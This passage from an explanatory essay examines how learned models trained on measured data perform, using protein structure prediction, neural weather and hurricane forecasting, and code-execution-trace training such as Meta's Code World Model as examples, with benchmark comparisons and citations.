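Protein structure prediction was unusually well suited to machine learning. The question has a clear input and, for most purposes, a single correct answer that researchers can score automatically. Experimenters had spent about fifty years and billions of dollars filling one public archive in a standard format, and CASP provided a fair test. Few sciences have all of these advantages. Where records are scarce, a general-purpose network may memorize them, so its designers have to build in knowledge of the subject, as AlphaFold 2's designers did with alignments, pairs and triangles. LeCun similarly says in the interview that the models that work well for proteins are "really specialized" and not generic.

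If 10,000 structures are nearly as good as the whole archive, as the retraining experiments indicate, other fields may need fewer measurements than the size of the Protein Data Bank suggests. But even the networks trained on 1,000 structures had alignments drawn from enormous sequence databases, and most sciences have nothing similar. Ahdritz and colleagues mention RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA, as a molecule with much less data. The Protein Data Bank had only 1,664 RNA structures when they wrote.

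Nielsen and LeCun suggest that knowledge from large datasets could help where data are scarce. Nielsen points to AlphaFold 2, which improved its structure predictions by learning to fill in hidden amino acids in plentiful genetic data. In 2023, Nielsen described the general idea as an intuition that might prove wrong. In 2026, LeCun still only hoped that researchers would be able to train a general model on measurements from many sources and then adjust it with a small amount of data from a particular experiment.

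AlphaFold 2's narrowness is therefore a good reason to doubt that every science will soon have an equivalent, but it is not evidence that human ability limits what a network can learn from measurements. In fields without a large archive of measurements, the more immediate obstacle is that someone still has to make them.

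## Weather models: learning from decades of atmospheric records

Scientists built the protein archive one experiment at a time, whereas weather services collected their records as a by-product of daily work, because every forecast starts with measurements of the current weather. Neural networks trained on these records now beat the best physics-based forecasts on many measures. Because professional forecasters publish hurricane predictions every six hours, researchers can also score people and a learned model on the same storms, a comparison that protein structures do not allow.

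### Forecasting with equations

Numerical weather prediction has been the standard forecasting method for decades. A supercomputer divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and starts from an estimate of the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity at each point. It uses equations for how air, heat and water move to calculate the state a few minutes later, and repeats this until it reaches the forecast date. Many clouds are smaller than the gaps between grid points, so scientists add approximate formulas for the clouds' effects.

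The leading physics models come from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). When the first strong learned models appeared, its most detailed single forecast was HRES, which has grid points about 11 km apart and covers the next ten days. Human forecasters compare several models, allow for each one's usual mistakes, and write the forecast that the public sees.

Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) point out in *GraphCast* that physics models become more accurate with more computing power but not with more historical data. If a model regularly forecasts nights in a valley as too warm, comparing its forecasts with the archive will reveal the error, but an expert still has to find the faulty formula and write a better one.

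### ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather

There are many weather stations in Europe and North America but few in the Andes or on the open ocean, and a neural network that predicts the whole atmosphere needs a value for every grid point. Most learned weather models therefore train on ERA5, an ECMWF reanalysis, or reconstruction of past weather, that fills the gaps by combining old observations with a physics model.

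The physics model first makes a short forecast. A procedure called data assimilation then corrects this forecast using measurements from the hours it covers, and the corrected state, or analysis, becomes the starting point for the next short forecast. Suppose the short forecast for one place is 15 degrees, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer there reads 12 degrees, with a typical error of 1 degree. If the two errors are independent, the best combination weights each value by the inverse of its squared error:

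(15/2² + 12/1²) / (1/2² + 1/1²) = 12.6 degrees

The expected squared error drops from 4 for the short forecast to 0.8 for the analysis. Producing ERA5 means solving a far larger version of this problem, in which a satellite measurement of one quantity can also correct estimates of other quantities nearby.

ERA5's values are recorded observations with an unusual kind of measurement error, part of which comes from the physics model used to produce them. People wrote that model's formulas, but the archive contains no human forecasts.

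### GraphCast

GraphCast, which Google DeepMind presented in 2022, was among the first learned models to beat HRES across most of a broad test. It takes as input the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier. Each state has 227 numbers at each of about a million grid points, roughly 28 km apart at the equator. Five of the numbers describe conditions at the surface, such as rainfall and temperature, and the rest give six quantities at each of 37 levels of the atmosphere.

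The network maps these numbers onto a mesh of 40,962 points covering the globe. Some links join neighboring points and others span long distances, so information can cross an ocean in a few of the network's 16 rounds of exchange. The network then maps the result back onto the original grid and predicts how each value will change over the next six hours. To forecast further ahead, GraphCast uses its own prediction as the new current state, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

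Lam and colleagues trained it on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. In simplified form, the loss is

loss = average over all steps t, places i and variables j of w_j × (p_tij − e_tij)²

Here p is GraphCast's prediction, e is the ERA5 value for the same time and place, and w_j gives some levels of the atmosphere more weight than others. At first the loss covered a single six-hour step. The researchers gradually increased this to 12 steps so that the network also learned to predict well from its own imperfect output.

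A bad forecast does not change the weather, so if GraphCast makes a poor prediction for noon, ERA5 still contains the correct target for 6 p.m. Chess records are different because once a program makes a move that the human player did not, the rest of the recorded game no longer shows the right reply.

Training GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 of Google's specialized chips. It could then produce a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip, compared with about an hour for HRES. Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on 1,380 targets, each a combination of a variable, an atmospheric level and a lead time. GraphCast had the smaller error on 90.3% of them. HRES did better mainly in the stratosphere, above most weather, where errors counted least in GraphCast's training loss. When the two highest levels in the test were excluded, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7%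 of the remaining targets.

For a fair test, GraphCast could not start with later measurements than HRES. ERA5 processes observations in 12-hour blocks, so its state for midnight uses measurements made up to nine hours later, while HRES's starting state uses measurements made up to only three hours later. Lam and colleagues therefore started GraphCast's forecasts at 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., when ERA5 has the same three-hour limit. They left rainfall out of the comparison because ERA5's rainfall data has known biases.

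### Beating the physics model behind the data

GraphCast forecast the weather better than ECMWF's physics-based model, even though that model helped produce GraphCast's training targets. By contrast, the chess network trained on Stockfish's estimates remained weaker than Stockfish against other programs. GraphCast could do better than its source because the target for, say, Wednesday evening includes measurements taken that evening, which weren't yet available when a physics forecast began on Monday.

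Suppose the physics model adds 0.4 degrees of warming error every six hours, and data assimilation then removes four fifths of the total error, as in the thermometer example. The error left in the archive settles at 0.1 degrees, because a fifth of 0.1 + 0.4 is 0.1. After a day without new measurements, a physics forecast that started from this state would be 0.1 + 4 × 0.4 = 1.7 degrees too warm. A network that learned to predict the archive perfectly would be only 0.1 degrees too warm.

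The advantage depends on measurements. Where there are none, assimilation cannot correct the physics model, so the archive keeps the model's errors and the network learns them. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) write in *WeatherNext 3* that analyses have known biases in rainfall and surface temperature, and that forecasts inherit them. A physics model's errors can therefore limit a learned model much as people's shared errors limit an imitator, but only to the extent that observations have not corrected them.

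### From one forecast to many

GraphCast's loss encourages vague forecasts. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, bringing 40-knot winds to one and leaving the other calm. A forecast that predicts the storm will hit one particular town has a mean squared error of 0 if it is right and 1,600 if it is wrong, or 800 on average. A forecast of 20 knots for both towns always scores 400, so training favors it even though neither town can have 20-knot winds.

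GraphCast's forecasts become blurrier at longer ranges, which gives it an advantage over HRES on this measure. Lam and colleagues tested how much this mattered by blurring both models' forecasts by the amount that made each most accurate. GraphCast was still better on 88.0% of targets.

A blurred forecast is of little use to someone deciding whether to evacuate a town. Weather services had long dealt with uncertainty by running an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts. The share of those forecasts with a storm in a given town estimates the storm's probability there. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023) built a learned ensemble with *GenCast*, a diffusion model that starts with random noise and gradually refines it into a possible state of the atmosphere. According to *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), GenCast forecasts the weather in 12-hour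 steps, feeding each result back in, and different noise gives a different forecast.

GenCast produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes and was better than ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, on 97.4% of 1,320 targets. Price and colleagues also report that it predicted extreme weather, tropical cyclones and wind power better than ENS. Because both systems are ensembles, blurring is a less plausible explanation for this result than it might be for GraphCast's.

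The usual score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For forecasts x_i and an outcome y, it is

CRPS = average of |x_i − y| − ½ × average of |x_i − x_j|

The second average covers all pairs of forecasts in the ensemble, and lower scores are better. For the two towns, an ensemble with one forecast of each possible outcome scores 20 − 10 = 10. A single forecast of 20 knots for both towns scores 20, and a single forecast that commits to one town also scores 20 on average. An ensemble that shows the real possibilities therefore scores better. Google's later models train directly on CRPS and add random noise inside the network to make the forecasts differ, which avoids GenCast's repeated refinement.

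### Learned models in daily use

ECMWF began running a learned model, the AIFS, alongside its physics model in February 2025. It added a learned ensemble that July and introduced a second version of the ensemble in May 2026. The US weather service started its own learned ensemble in December 2025.

WeatherNext 3, Google's current model, went into use in September 2026. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) lists Search, Maps and the Gemini assistant among the products that use it. The model produces 64 forecasts for the next 15 days, with hourly surface conditions on a grid as fine as that of HRES.

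Rasp and colleagues, who built WeatherNext 3, report that its medium-range forecasts of conditions above the surface have errors roughly 5% lower than those of WeatherNext 2. They are about as accurate as the forecasts WeatherNext 2 made six hours closer to the event. That gain took little more than a year, whereas physics-based forecasting traditionally gained about a day per decade. In a six-week comparison in summer 2026, WeatherNext 3 also beat ECMWF's learned ensemble by about 10% on conditions above the surface during the first week of the forecast. Six weeks is a small sample, and Google was testing its own model.

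These systems still depend on physics models. Each needs an estimate of the current atmosphere to start from, which comes from analyses that a physics model helps to produce.

### A learned model against hurricane forecasters

The tests above compare learned models with other computer models, but hurricane forecasts allow a comparison with people. The US National Hurricane Center predicts each storm's position and strongest sustained wind up to five days ahead. Its forecasters can consult every available model before deciding on the official forecast. After the season, the center compares their forecasts with its "best track", a final estimate of where each storm went and how strong it was.

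The center first used AI models in its live forecasting in 2025. Wallace Hogsett, then its science operations officer, told the National Weather Service that staff tested the models with partners before using them for operational decisions, and added them to the other guidance as forecasters gained experience. Forecasters could therefore consider Google's predictions, and the official forecast reflects both their judgment and the models they consulted.

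The table's results come from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the center's official assessment of the 2025 season. Each cell lists the forecasters' average error, then that of Google DeepMind's model. Track errors are in nautical miles (about 1.85 km each) and wind errors are in knots.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic track | Eastern Pacific track | Atlantic wind | Eastern Pacific wind |
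|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 / 26.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
| 48 | 49.2 / 41.4 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 72 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
| 96 | 113.9 / 111.7 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
| 120 | 168.5 / 173.1 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

Google's model predicted storm tracks better than the forecasters did at most lead times. Its track error was 18% smaller three days ahead in the Atlantic and 27% smaller four days ahead in the eastern Pacific. Its wind speed predictions were about as accurate as the forecasters' in the Atlantic, but less accurate at every lead time in the eastern Pacific.

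The forecasters were strong competition. Their Atlantic track errors were smaller than their previous five-year average at every forecast range, and in the eastern Pacific they set accuracy records for forecasts one to five days ahead. Google's model was also at a disadvantage because its latest run is not ready when the official forecast is due. The comparison therefore uses an earlier run, adjusted to match the storm's current position.

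The model also did better than a weighted combination of other models that the center uses, which corrects for each model's past biases. In the Atlantic, Google's track errors were smaller than this combination's at every forecast range except five days. Such a combination averages out errors that differ between models, and it also removes some of the errors they share if those errors appeared in past storms.

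One season is limited evidence. The five-day Atlantic comparison covers only 59 forecasts, and successive forecasts for one storm tend to go wrong in the same way. Google's model also started too late to cover the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific.

Preliminary results for 2026 support the same conclusion. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports figures that James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, compiled up to September 6. Across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, Google's track errors at five days were up to 30% smaller than the forecasters', while its wind errors were about the same. The center published its official assessment of 2025 at the end of March 2026, so the one for 2026 is probably months away. It will contain less evidence about strong Atlantic storms, because Isaias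 was the only Atlantic hurricane that year, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

Isaias was a success for the learned models. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first forecast a track toward southeastern Louisiana, while Google's predicted the western Florida Panhandle, where Isaias came ashore near Destin on October 9. According to *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026), Google's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead, while the main European and American physics ensembles were at least a day late.

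A model can have smaller average errors than forecasters and still do parts of their job less well. Lowry says the center will accept a somewhat less accurate forecast to avoid one that changes direction every six hours, because sudden changes make evacuations hard for officials to plan. Google's model had the smallest track errors for Hurricane Lowell in 2026, but its early predictions shifted much more than the official ones. From 2023 to 2025, forecasters were also better than the models in the center's comparison at predicting rapid intensification, an increase in wind speed of at least 30 knots in a day.

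The targets help explain why another learned model did poorly on wind. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that ECMWF's learned model also had smaller track errors than the official forecast in 2025, but had no skill at predicting intensity. Forecasters use "no skill" to mean doing no better than a simple formula based on how past storms behaved. A hurricane's strongest winds form a narrow ring around the eye, and a coarse grid like ERA5's smooths them out. A model that learns from such data tends to predict hurricanes that are too weak.

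Google's hurricane model also trained on global analyses, but it learned to predict the position and wind speed in best-track records directly as well. Analysts produce those records from satellite images, aircraft measurements and other evidence, using some judgment about how much to smooth the track, so their role is similar to that of the crystallographers who produced AlphaFold's targets. The two models differ in other ways, so comparing them is not a controlled test. But ECMWF introduced a simple correction to its model's output in August 2026, and Lowry reports that it reduced the intensity error for 2025 storms to a third of its previous size. This suggests that the output already contained much of the information needed to predict a storm's strength.

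### Learning from raw observations

Researchers have tried several ways of training weather models on the measurements themselves, to avoid any errors the physics model leaves in the analysis.

Aardvark Weather, which Anna Allen and colleagues presented in 2025, takes measurements from stations, ships, balloons and satellites and produces a forecast without running a physics model. It beat the US weather service's main global physics model for several variables and lead times. Its forecasts for individual stations were useful up to ten days ahead and competitive with a system that includes human forecasters' input. But Aardvark was still trained to match ERA5 for its global maps, so its training data still depended on a physics model.

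GraphDOP, which Mihai Alexe and colleagues at ECMWF presented in 2024, uses no analysis at all. It learns from past measurements to predict future ones, such as the radiation a satellite will detect or the temperature a station will record. Satellites detect radiation almost everywhere, while thermometers measure temperature in relatively few places, so the network has to learn how radiation and temperature are related. Alexe and colleagues report skillful forecasts up to five days ahead, compared with 15 days for GenCast.

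WeatherNext 3 starts from an analysis and the latest satellite images, and its targets include analyses, rainfall estimates and measurements from thousands of weather stations.

| System | Input | Training targets |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | Analysis | Analysis |
| Aardvark Weather | Observations | Analysis and station measurements |
| GraphDOP | Observations | Observations |
| WeatherNext 3 | Analysis and satellite images | Analysis, rainfall estimates, station measurements and storm records |

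To test the value of the station measurements, Rasp and colleagues kept 5% of the land stations out of training. At these stations, WeatherNext 3's short-range temperature predictions had a CRPS up to 40% lower than ECMWF's physics ensemble and up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2. Some of the gain comes from local detail, because the model receives the exact height of each location, while an analysis gives one value for a whole grid cell. The station measurements also provide an independent test, whereas a model can score well against an analysis by repeating the analysis's errors.

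The rainfall results show why an independent test matters. WeatherNext 3's main rainfall forecast had errors up to 60% lower than earlier global models' when checked against a satellite product, 30% lower against ground radar, and 10% lower against rain gauges. The model had trained on the same satellite product for another of its rainfall forecasts, which may have helped it in the satellite comparison. The gain against rain gauges is smaller but more convincing, though gauges are rare in many parts of the world.

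Raw observations are also sparse in some regions, where adding data from an analysis can improve training even though the analysis contains errors. When Rasp and colleagues trained the temperature predictions only on real stations, they saw strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. For each hour, they then chose 2,000 random locations and added the analysis's values there as if they were station readings. This mostly solved the problem and did not make predictions at the excluded stations worse.

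### Storms missing from the records

The strongest storms are rare, and a future storm may be stronger than any in the archive. Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether a learned model can predict such a storm in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no examples.

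The researchers trained several versions of FourCastNet, an earlier learned weather model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version received all the data. From the second version's data, they removed all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual five-level scale. A third version lacked these storms only in the North Atlantic, and a fourth only in the western Pacific. They then tested all the versions on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

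The versions forecast ordinary global weather about equally well. But the one trained without strong cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately, so it had not learned from weaker storms how strong a cyclone can become. The versions that lacked strong storms in only one ocean had some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. This surprised the researchers because the inputs contain a lot of information about location.

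This comparison isolates the coverage limit unusually well. Every version used the same network design and ERA5 targets, so human judgment cannot explain the failure. The comparison also shows that a good average score can hide the problem. A physics model has an advantage because its equations apply to record storms as well as weak ones, though its approximate formulas may not.

Later work found the same combination of failure and partial transfer in other models. Sun and colleagues studied the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024, which brought about twice as much rain as any event in the training data for that region. GraphCast predicted it eight days ahead. They attribute this to similar or stronger storms from other regions in the training data, and found no evidence that the model had extrapolated from weaker ones. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared HRES, a physics-based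 model, with GraphCast and other learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. HRES was more accurate at almost every forecast range, and the learned models predicted too few records.

Learned weather models have difficulty with storms that behave in rare ways, as well as with storms of rare strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) evaluates Pangu-Weather, a Chinese learned model, on storms from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better than physics models overall, but worse when a storm turned suddenly, as Typhoon Khanun did in 2023.

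*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) revisits these concerns by testing newer models (GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and the method behind WeatherNext 2) on 178 tropical cyclones. The two models in operational use improved on ECMWF's physics ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the whole globe. This is good evidence that cyclones in general are not a weak point of learned models. It does not contradict the experiment with withheld storms, because these models had strong cyclones in their training data. The operational models' predicted storm strengths also stayed close to those in ERA5, even after further training on newer ECMWF analyses.

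Developers could add simulated storms that are stronger than any on record, but no measurements would then correct the physics model's mistakes about them.

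## Code execution traces: learning what programs do

Programmers can run almost any program whenever they like and have the computer record every step, whereas meteorologists cannot stage a record-breaking hurricane to fill a gap in their archive.

A file of source code is human behavioral data because it records what a programmer chose to write. A model that learns to predict such files learns what programmers tend to write next. An execution trace records which lines the computer ran, in what order, and how the variables changed. The difference is easiest to see in a program with a mistake. The programmer who wrote this five-line Python function wanted the average of a list of numbers.

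```python
def average(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        total = n
    return total / len(numbers)
```

If we run it on the numbers 2, 4 and 9 and print the variables after each line, we get this trace.

| Line that ran | n | total |
|---|---|---|
| total = 0 | none yet | 0 |
| for n in numbers | 2 | 0 |
| total = n | 2 | 2 |
| for n in numbers | 4 | 2 |
| total = n | 4 | 4 |
| for n in numbers | 9 | 4 |
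| total = n | 9 | 9 |
| for n in numbers (none left) | 9 | 9 |
| return total / len(numbers) | 9 | 9, so the function returns 3 |

The average of 2, 4 and 9 is 5. The fourth line of the function should add n to the total, but it replaces the total with n, so the total ends up as just the last number. Someone who trusts the function's name will expect 5, and a model trained only on source code might too, because functions called "average" usually work. The trace does not depend on what the programmer meant, so it is as accurate for a faulty program as for a correct one.

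Traces also have almost no measurement error. A program given the same input does the same thing every time, unless it relies on something like the clock or random numbers. *CodeAlchemy* (Gupta, Prasad and Panda, 2026) ran each of its programs three times and discarded those whose traces differed.

Predicting a trace can be useful when running the code to get the exact one is impractical. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, give the examples of programs that are incomplete, need other software that is hard to install, or take hours to run. Researchers also hope that a model that can predict what code does will write better code. Attempts to train networks to predict what programs do go back to 2014 work by Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever, cited in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026).

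### Meta's Code World Model

In September 2025, Meta released the Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion parameters. A world model predicts how a situation will change after an action, and here the situation is the state of a running program. Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues (*CWM*, 2025) first trained the model on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code, then on another 5 trillion in a second stage called mid-training. About 30% of the mid-training tokens came from data collected for this stage, mainly execution traces and recorded sessions of a software agent.

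The traces cover more than 120 million Python functions, as well as solutions to contest problems and tests from real software projects. For each trace, the model receives the source code and a marked starting point. It then alternates between predicting which line the computer will execute next and predicting what values the variables will have after that line runs. Partway through the example above, n is 4 and total is still 2. The model should predict that "total = n" runs next, and then that total becomes 4. Predicting the next line requires following loops and conditions, and predicting the values requires working out what each operation does.

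Copet and colleagues tested the finished model on CruxEval, a set of short Python functions with inputs and outputs. When it wrote out a trace, it predicted about 97% of both the lines and the variable states exactly, and 88% of the final results. When it had to give the result in one step, without a trace, it was right only 58% of the time. With ordinary written reasoning it was right 94% of the time, but it used more than twice as many tokens as with the trace.

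In the 3 million agent sessions, software agents tried to fix faults in real projects. A software agent is a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands. Slightly more than half of the tasks were problems that people had reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For the others, the researchers damaged working code automatically, for example by swapping two variables. Each session contains the agent's commands and the output they produced, such as error messages and test results.

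The model learned to predict both the commands and the replies, although the researchers left out a random half of the replies because the replies varied so little. They kept sessions in which the agent failed to fix the fault. The error message after a failed edit is as good a record as any other reply, even though the edit itself is a poor example to copy.

### What each kind of data added

To find out which data helped, Copet and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that compares models trained with and without particular kinds of data. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens, then continued training it on four mixes of data for 1 trillion tokens each. One mix had none of the data being tested. The others added three kinds of data in turn, starting with pull requests, which are changes developers have proposed to projects on GitHub.

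CruxEval supplied two of the tests: output prediction, where the model gives a function's result for a known input, and input prediction, where it finds an input that produces a known result. SWE-bench Verified tested the ability to write software. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes it as 500 GitHub problems, screened for quality by people, from Python projects. A solution counts if the changed program passes tests for the reported problem and still passes the tests for its other functions.

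| Data added | CruxEval output | CruxEval input | Error on developers' fixes | Error on agent sessions | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 45.4% | 44.1% | 0.64 | 0.39 | 14.6% |
| Pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 0.54 | 0.38 | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, traces and agent sessions | 74.5% | 54.8% | 0.54 | 0.29 | 22.1% |

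The two error columns measure how badly the model predicted the text of the correct fixes and of agent sessions on the SWE-bench problems, so lower is better. For the last column, the models had some further training on instructions and worked examples, but no reinforcement learning.

Each type of training data mostly helped the model predict what that data recorded. Pull requests helped it predict developers' fixes, agent sessions helped it predict agent sessions, and traces raised output prediction by 29.3 percentage points. Traces also helped somewhat with input prediction, which the model was not directly trained to do. But they barely changed the score on SWE-bench Verified, which fell from 18.6% to 18.4%, a difference of one problem out of 500.

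This is less surprising given that a trace leaves out information needed to fix a fault. A programmer has to find the right file, work out what is wrong and choose a change. The trace of the "average" function shows that it returns 3, but not that it should return 5 or that adding a plus sign to the fourth line would fix it. Agent sessions contain attempted repairs and their results, and adding them raised the share of solved problems by 3.7 points.

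The experiment suggests that transfer to writing software needed records of actions and their results, but it has two gaps. No model was trained on agent sessions without traces, so the experiment can't rule out that the traces made the sessions more useful. The agents in the sessions were also much larger language models, with 70 billion and 235 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model learned to predict their commands as well as the computer's replies, so it may have gained by imitating stronger programmers rather than by learning how computers respond. Training one model only on the commands and another only on the replies would help separate these two explanations.

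Adding human behavioral data in the form of pull requests, which record what developers chose to change, raised the score by 4 points, as much as adding agent sessions did. Chance could also explain some of these gains, since a score near 20% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Later work makes it more likely that the gain from agent sessions is real. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports that mid-training on such sessions raised another model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 50.3% to more than 61%, though it does not compare them with traces.

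### Newer tests of whether traces help

Gupta and colleagues ran a similar comparison with models of 3 billion parameters. They had a language model add commands to real programs to print selected events, and collected traces from 1.3 million files in 14 programming languages. They then trained two models on 100 billion tokens of mixed data, one with these traces and one without.

| Test | With traces | Without traces |
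|---|---|---|
| Trace prediction (overlap with the true trace, out of 100) | 12.1 | 0.75 |
| CruxEval output | 40.8% | 38.5% |
| CruxEval input | 37.7% | 37.8% |
| HumanEval (writing short Python programs) | 40.2% | 42.7% |
| MBPP (writing short Python programs) | 38.6% | 31.0% |
| Writing programs in Go | 53.6% | 17.8% |

Trace prediction again showed by far the largest relative improvement, though it remained poor. The gain on CruxEval was much smaller than Meta's, probably because Gupta and colleagues had far fewer traces and recorded only some of the events in each program.

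The results for writing programs are mixed. The large gain in Go, another programming language, is less impressive next to the 74.7% scored by a model trained only on ordinary code. The traces may have repaired some of the damage done by other parts of the training mix without teaching the model anything new about Go. Style also affects these scores. In another experiment by Gupta and colleagues, a model scored only 5.6% on MBPP, which they attribute largely to the model correcting function names that the tests expected in their original form.

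Researchers also disagree about earlier evidence. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) cites four studies from 2025 in which traces gave mixed results, small gains in writing code, or worse performance. Copet and colleagues cite one of those studies, by Jordi Armengol-Estapé and others, as evidence that training on traces helps.

Maimon and colleagues, several of whom work at Meta, provide the best evidence so far that predicting execution can help a model write code. They had a language model rewrite traces as plain-English explanations and discarded those that ended with the wrong output, though the rest could still contain wrong steps. Adding these explanations to the training of a 7-billion-parameter model raised its CruxEval output score from 48.5% to 75.5%, a gain close to that in Meta's ablation.

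Maimon and colleagues then tested whether the Code World Model could use such predictions to correct its own programs. The model wrote a solution to a contest problem, predicted what it would print for the example inputs, compared the prediction with the correct output, and revised the program if they differed. When the model used this procedure without further training, its success rate on one set of problems fell from 49.0% to 44.2%. It often predicted the output incorrectly or ignored the comparison.

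The same procedure worked after reinforcement learning on both solving problems and predicting outputs. It solved 63.2% of the problems, compared with 60.8% for a model trained only to solve them. Running the programs instead of predicting their output gave 65.3%. The benefit is small, but it suggests that the model had to learn how to use its predictions as well as how to make them.

### Long runs and strings of text

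Rahmani examined where the Code World Model's predictions fail and found that some traces are too long. The "average" function would execute about 2,000 lines for a list of 1,000 numbers. At roughly 23 tokens per step, the mean in Meta's test, the trace would need about 46,000 tokens, but Rahmani allowed at most 8,000. The function is only five lines long, so the length of a program is a poor guide to the length of its trace.

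Strings, which are sequences of characters such as words, caused most of the other errors. They made up 46% of the correct outputs on CruxEval but accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. To check whether the programs were just harder, Rahmani built new ones by chaining several simple operations. The model made no mistakes on programs with five operations on numbers, lists and other non-string data, although there were only 70 of them.

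For strings, Rahmani chose operations that the model performed correctly about 95% of the time when they occurred alone. If errors in successive operations were independent, the model should get five in a row right about 79% of the time, but it did so 25% of the time.

Rahmani attributes this to language models processing text as tokens, since the same characters can form different tokens in different contexts. The separator "-." is a single token on its own, but that token does not appear in the string "a-.-.b", so a model told to split the string at the separator has no matching token to find. This explanation fits the errors, but Rahmani did not test it by training a model that reads individual characters.

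A third experiment tested whether the model could track values over long runs. Each program repeatedly shuffled the values of five variables, up to 128 times, and the model's accuracy collapsed after 64 shuffles. Most failures began when the model predicted a line other than the next one in the program, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model still got the values right 90% of the time after 128 shuffles.

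Programs that never stop raise a different problem. No finite trace can show that a program will run forever, so more traces cannot remove this limit on coverage. Copet and colleagues tested the Code World Model on 230 programs, half of which never stopped for some input. When it answered immediately, it was right 37% of the time, while always answering that the program stops would have scored 50%. When it reasoned in writing first, it scored 94%, but so did Qwen3-32B, a model of the same size without Meta's trace training.

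### Skipping steps with a neural debugger

Programmers usually use a debugger to run a program to a chosen line, pause there and display the variables, rather than following the program one line at a time. Beck and colleagues trained language models to predict what a debugger would display after such commands, which could avoid the need to write out a long trace.

Beck and colleagues converted Meta's traces into debugging sessions and used them to train the Code World Model further. On CruxEval, the new model predicted a function's output in a single jump 77.9% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the original. Its accuracy rose to 83.2% when the command also named the line at which the function would return its result. A model with only 1.8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on debugging sessions alone, reached 57.7% when given that line.

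Predictions became less accurate as jumps skipped more steps. Most errors were in the values of variables, while the models usually predicted the next line correctly. Rahmani found the opposite pattern of errors in long runs, but those programs consisted of many nearly identical lines, which are easy to confuse.

The new models can also work backward from a result to an input that might have produced it. Often more than one input is correct. The faulty "average" function, for instance, returns 3 for any list of three numbers that ends in 9. Beck and colleagues therefore accepted any input that gave the right output, and the larger model found one 66.5% of the time.

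The commands in the training sessions were random. Beck and colleagues wanted the model to learn how programs respond, not how skilled developers search for faults, so they did not need expert examples. They have not yet tested whether such a model helps anyone repair a program.

### Where people still enter

People wrote most of the code that Meta traced, so the data will lack the kinds of programs that nobody publishes. Human authorship does not make the traces less accurate, and a model can learn as much about Python from a beginner's faulty program as from an expert's program.

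Language models supplied much of the rest. One model wrote many of the inputs for the traced functions. It also wrote solutions to contest problems, and Copet and colleagues kept a mix of right and wrong ones. Like the human programmers, the model chose which programs and inputs the data cover, and the traces came from running those programs on a computer.

In the agent sessions, only the computer's replies are recorded observations. The commands came from language models that had learned largely from human text, so a model that copies these commands could inherit the agents' shared errors, such as a habit of looking for faults in the wrong place. The final test also depends on people, because a SWE-bench solution counts only if it passes tests written by the project's developers.

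None of these studies measured how well people trace the same programs by hand, so their results cannot show whether the models are superhuman at the task. Two earlier papers involved people but did not compare their scores with a model's. For *Code Execution with Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), two programmers with at least five years' experience judged 50 of a model's traces but did not produce their own. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made some of the same mistakes as students, including tracing code incorrectly.

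Any such comparison would depend heavily on how much time people had, since a programmer with enough time can probably trace most of CruxEval's short functions by hand. The computer that produced the targets makes no such mistakes, and no model described here matches its accuracy.

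## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the law behind it

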